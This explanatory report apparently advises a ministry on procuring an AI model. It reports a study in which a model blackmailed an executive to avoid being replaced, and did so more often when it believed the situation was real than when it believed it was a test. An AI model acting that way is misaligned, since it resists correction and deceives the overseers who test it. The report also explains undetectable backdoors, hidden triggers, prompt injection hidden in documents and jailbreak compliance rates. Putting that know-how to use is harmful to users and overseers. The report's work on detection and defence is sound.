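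Measuring the gap did not reveal its cause. Volkswagen learned of the results in March 2014 and gave regulators false technical explanations for more than a year. It confessed only after regulators threatened not to certify its 2016 models, and the first employee to reveal the truth defied his supervisors' instructions. The company pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties over about 590,000 cars, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

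A gap between tested and live behaviour isn't proof of fraud either. Britain, France and Germany later tested almost 150 diesel models on the road, and about 90% exceeded the emissions limit they had met in the laboratory, according to a University of Michigan article. The manufacturers didn't hide what their cars were doing and claimed that legal exemptions covered it. The ministry's contract should therefore require the company to explain any such gap, and let the ministry suspend the service until it does.

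### Models that recognise tests

A language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because its training text includes many published tests and discussions of testing. Volkswagen's cars, by contrast, could recognise an emissions test only because engineers wrote software to do it.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 conversations, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models how likely each one was to be a test. Given one conversation of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would give the test the higher rating about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

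Recognising a test matters only if the model then behaves differently. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic put their company's Claude Opus 4 in charge of a fictional firm's email, where it could blackmail an executive who planned to replace it. The model blackmailed him in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. This is a correlation, since the researchers sorted the runs afterwards, and something else may have influenced both the belief and the behaviour. But if the belief did cause the difference, test results could be badly wrong. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and misbehaves at those two rates. Testers would then measure

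0.9 × 6.5% + 0.1 × 55% ≈ 11%,

about a fifth of the rate in real use.

Regulators responded to the Volkswagen case by making tests less predictable. Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reports that, within days of publicly accusing the company, the US Environmental Protection Agency told manufacturers it would add tests designed to detect software like Volkswagen's. Carder and colleagues suggested testing with surprise driving patterns, or ones that change periodically.

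The ministry can replay questions its officials have already asked. If it gives the deposited copy the same text, instructions and date that the live system received, the copy cannot distinguish the replay from the original. Replays show only how the model handles cases that have already come up, so the ministry will also need invented tenders, which a model might recognise as invented. It could train a separate classifier to tell invented tenders from real ones, and revise the invented ones until the classifier does little better than guessing.

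### Triggers that tests rarely meet

Volkswagen's cars exceeded the limit in most ordinary driving, so testing two of them was enough. A hidden trigger has the opposite pattern, because the model behaves properly almost all the time. Suppose one ordinary input in a million sets it off. The chance that 10,000 random tests include such an input is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1%.

The ministry's officials, who send 20,000 questions a day, would hit the trigger about once every 50 days. A state-backed operator would probably choose a trigger that nobody would type by accident. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁴ six-word sequences, and trying them all at a billion per second would take more than 30 million years.

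Real triggers may be easier to activate than this suggests. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports experiments in which words other than the planted trigger also set off the bad behaviour, and the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. However, an operator might be able to make its trigger more precise. Adversarial training sometimes did this by accident in Anthropic's experiments with hidden behaviours.

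### Undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, for some models, better testing methods cannot be relied on to find every trigger, if standard assumptions in cryptography hold.

Their theorem is about classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, such as loans to approve and loans to refuse. A dishonest trainer delivers a classifier and keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can slightly change any input so that the classifier gives the answer they want. The theorem has two parts, each covering testers with a different level of access.

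| What the tester has | Models covered | Assumption | What is proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to any questions it chooses | Any classifier | One-way functions exist | Without the key, no efficient tester can find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original |
| All the weights and the training data | Two kinds of network with a single hidden layer of randomly chosen features | Certain problems about lattices, or about finding hidden patterns in random data, are hard | No efficient tester can distinguish the backdoored model from an honest one noticeably better than by guessing |

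A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on such functions. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. In practice, this includes any method that could work on large models.

In the first case, a tester who holds the weights still can't find an input that sets off the backdoor, but may notice that the model contains one, because the proof does not require the trainer to hide it from someone who examines the weights. In the second case, a tester who holds the weights can't even tell that the model contains a backdoor.

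In the second result, the dishonest trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Checks on training could therefore miss a backdoor even with a perfect proof that the company ran the right program on the right documents. The ministry would also have to supply the random numbers, including those that set the starting weights, or verify where they came from.

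The theorem doesn't show that any commercial model has a backdoor, or that someone with the weights of a large language model could never find one, since the second part covers much simpler networks. Goldwasser and colleagues also left open whether their second kind of backdoor could survive the usual training process, in which developers start from random weights and adjust all of them over many steps. The theorem covers what testers can learn from the finished model, so a witness, a seized computer or a record of the random numbers could still expose the company.

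*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) has since extended the result for testers with the weights to a large class of deep networks. Even a tester with unlimited computing power could hardly distinguish the two models. However, this is a different kind of backdoor, which lets the trainer find very different inputs that the network treats as almost the same. The networks the paper covers are also generally simpler than language models.

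Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a result that favours the defender. It applies to an operator that plants a trigger only by labelling training examples, marking which inputs should set off the bad behaviour. The argument is short:

1. The operator's training run turns a set of labelled examples into a model that recognises the trigger.
2. A defender with equally many labelled examples can carry out the same kind of training run.
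3. The defender then also has a model that recognises the trigger, with about the same accuracy.

So a defender can learn any trigger that an operator can teach in this way. Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with the proof. But the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the trigger, and access to the weights doesn't automatically provide them. The proof also doesn't apply if the operator edits the weights directly or tampers with the random numbers, and a state-backed operator could do either.

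### How well searches work

These theorems leave many cases in which a search might succeed. In *AuditBench*, all 56 models with planted behaviours were versions of a Llama model with 70 billion weights, the same size as the ministry's. Sheshadri and colleagues gave an AI agent 16 attempts to find each model's planted behaviour with each set of tools. The agent made ten guesses per attempt, and an attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

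| What the agent could use | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Conversation with the model | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus records of a standard automated audit | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus a method of pushing the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Conversation, plus a second model that wrote many varied texts for it to continue | 58.0% |

The best method failed in 42% of attempts, even with a generous allowance of ten guesses. Its success rate rose to 87% for models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The benefit largely disappeared for models that had learned from demonstrations and then received the stronger training not to confess. In one of the easier groups, tools for inspecting the model's internals raised the average success rate only from 40% to 47%.

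A newer method needs the weights because it fine-tunes a limited number of them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports tests of it on smaller models released alongside those 56. An initial check found that the planted behaviour appeared when it should in only 7 of 13 models, and the method then worked on all seven. Seven successes out of seven are consistent with a true success rate as low as 65%, and an operator's hidden behaviour may not appear as clearly as the planted behaviours did in those seven models.

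Researchers have had more success with triggers that always produce the same output. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that needs no advance knowledge of the trigger. It detected 36 of 41 models with such triggers and flagged none of 13 clean models, though with so few clean models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as a fifth. When the trigger made a model write insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of the six models tested. A preference for certain bidders would be more like insecure code, because it could be expressed in many ways.

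Another method can find phrases related to a trigger even when it doesn't find the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model that turned abusive when a prompt began with a special marker containing the word "deployment". The method's top suggestions included "you are now deployed". None of them produced the abuse, but they would have helped an investigator narrow the search for the trigger.

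A detector may also be able to catch a trigger as it fires. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at Inria used the internal activity of two small models to separate prompts with a known trigger from ordinary ones almost perfectly. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also cites detectors that scored above 99% on test models without knowing the trigger in advance. Such a detector could run in the live service, but even a 1% false-alarm rate would burden officials with 200 false alarms a day on the ministry's 20,000 daily questions. Monitoring only the 40 daily bid comparisons would reduce this to about two a week, which officials could easily investigate.

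### Removing a trigger without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) introduces a way to remove undetectable backdoors, and compares it to washing your hands without first looking for germs.

For example, suppose a program adds numbers but gives wrong answers for some inputs, and someone has corrupted its answer to 37 + 58. The user picks a random number, such as 14, and asks for 37 + 14, then 58 − 14, then the sum of those two results, 51 + 44. The answer is 95, and the program is never asked for 37 + 58. If 15% of all answers are wrong at random, all three steps are right about 61% of the time. The user can repeat the process with other random numbers and take the most common answer, which will almost certainly be correct.

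This works because addition has a known structure, which lets the user replace one question with several random ones. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved that similar methods remove backdoors when the correct answers nearly follow certain kinds of rule, including linear formulas, polynomials and shallow decision trees. The methods need only the model's answers, not its weights, and do not assume the model is honest. But nobody knows a rule of this kind for deciding which of two bridge designs is better value.

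The ministry could still use the idea without the proof. Before each comparison, its own software could replace the bidders' names and countries with letters, and a model from another supplier could rewrite the documents in a standard form. The rewriting would probably remove a trigger phrase hidden in a tender, and the model comparing the bids would have fewer clues about who was bidding. It might still recognise a home-country firm from the type of bridge the firm proposes. The second supplier's model could also introduce errors, so the ministry would have to check the rewritten documents against the originals.

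### Models that anyone can download

If a model's weights can be downloaded, the ministry can run it on its own machines and doesn't need to trust an outside operator. But the developer may have published little about the training data, owes the ministry no explanations, and can't recall a faulty copy. Ansari notes that anyone who fine-tunes such a model can remove its safeguards, so the ministry should get its copy from the original developer.

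Several of the most widely used downloadable models come from Chinese companies, which raises a worry similar to the one about TikTok. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. One set of tests hid malicious instructions in material the models had to work with. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on American frontier models. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

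The first of those measurements should worry a ministry that feeds bidders' documents to a model, since any bidder could hide an instruction in a document. These measurements of behaviour provide little evidence of intent, because a developer that spent less on safety training could get the same results without wanting to harm anyone.

In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike reported that irrelevant details about the customer affected the security of code written by DeepSeek-R1. The code had serious security flaws 19% of the time when the request contained no politically sensitive details, and 27% of the time when the request was for an industrial control system in Tibet. In 1,000 requests of each kind, that would be about 80 more flawed programs, while chance would usually account for fewer than 20. CrowdStrike ran its own downloaded copy of the model, so a filter on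 DeepSeek's service couldn't have caused the difference.

The cause of the flaws has to be inferred. CrowdStrike thought deliberate sabotage unlikely and suggested that the flaws were a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules. A customer in Tibet would have reason to avoid the model either way, but the cause matters for predicting what else might go wrong. A side effect would probably appear with many politically sensitive subjects, so testers could find it by trying a range of them, whereas a saboteur could choose a single subject that no tester would think of.

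### Sampling, incident reports and limits on use

Testers can't think of every case, so the ministry should also check the model's answers to officials' real questions. Suppose specialists redo four of each day's 40 bid comparisons without seeing the model's answers, or 1,000 over 250 working days. If a bias helped home-country bidders in 5% of comparisons and hurt them in 3%, the difference would be about 20 comparisons. Chance alone would often produce a difference of eight or nine, so a year of sampling would give only moderately strong evidence of the bias. Testing the deposited copy on 10,000 swapped pairs of bids would make the same bias unmistakable.

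Sampling is more useful for finding problems that nobody thought to test for, because real tenders may contain phrases, formats and combinations of bidders that no tester would invent. The ministry could also rerun all 40 comparisons every day with the bidders' countries swapped, at very little expense. It could then send any case where the verdict changes to an official before anyone relies on it. That would stop some bad answers from being used, which matters most when the operator doesn't fear getting caught.

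Incident reports can reveal rarer problems if several customers share them. A trigger that the ministry meets once in 50 days would come up about every five days across ten ministries of the same size. Each report would also supply an example of a triggered input, which Kaneko's defender needs in order to learn to recognise the trigger. Someone still has to notice that an answer is wrong, so officials should have an easy way to flag a summary that doesn't match the documents. The ministry should keep the full record of every flagged answer.

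Staff reports of deception should go to someone outside the company. Volkswagen's engineers objected to the test-recognising software in 2006 and again when the company expanded it, but only to their own managers. In 2012 two supervisors who saw a document explaining how it worked told the engineers to destroy it. A contract could give the operator's staff a protected way to report to the ministry or its monitor, which might uncover a deception that no test of the model would find.

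Limits on use reduce the damage from whatever the checks miss. The ministry can stop the model from sending messages or changing files, so that an instruction hidden in a tender can affect only the text an official reads. It can also keep the model away from large contracts. Suppose a foreign government would value one distorted decision on a big contract at $50 million. If the ministry uses the model only for contracts where a distortion is worth $100,000, the operator would need 500 distorted decisions to gain as much. Suppose officials redo 1% of comparisons at random and recognise half of the distorted ones they see. They would catch a single distortion only 0.5% of the time, but they would catch at least one of the 500 with probability

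1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 92%.
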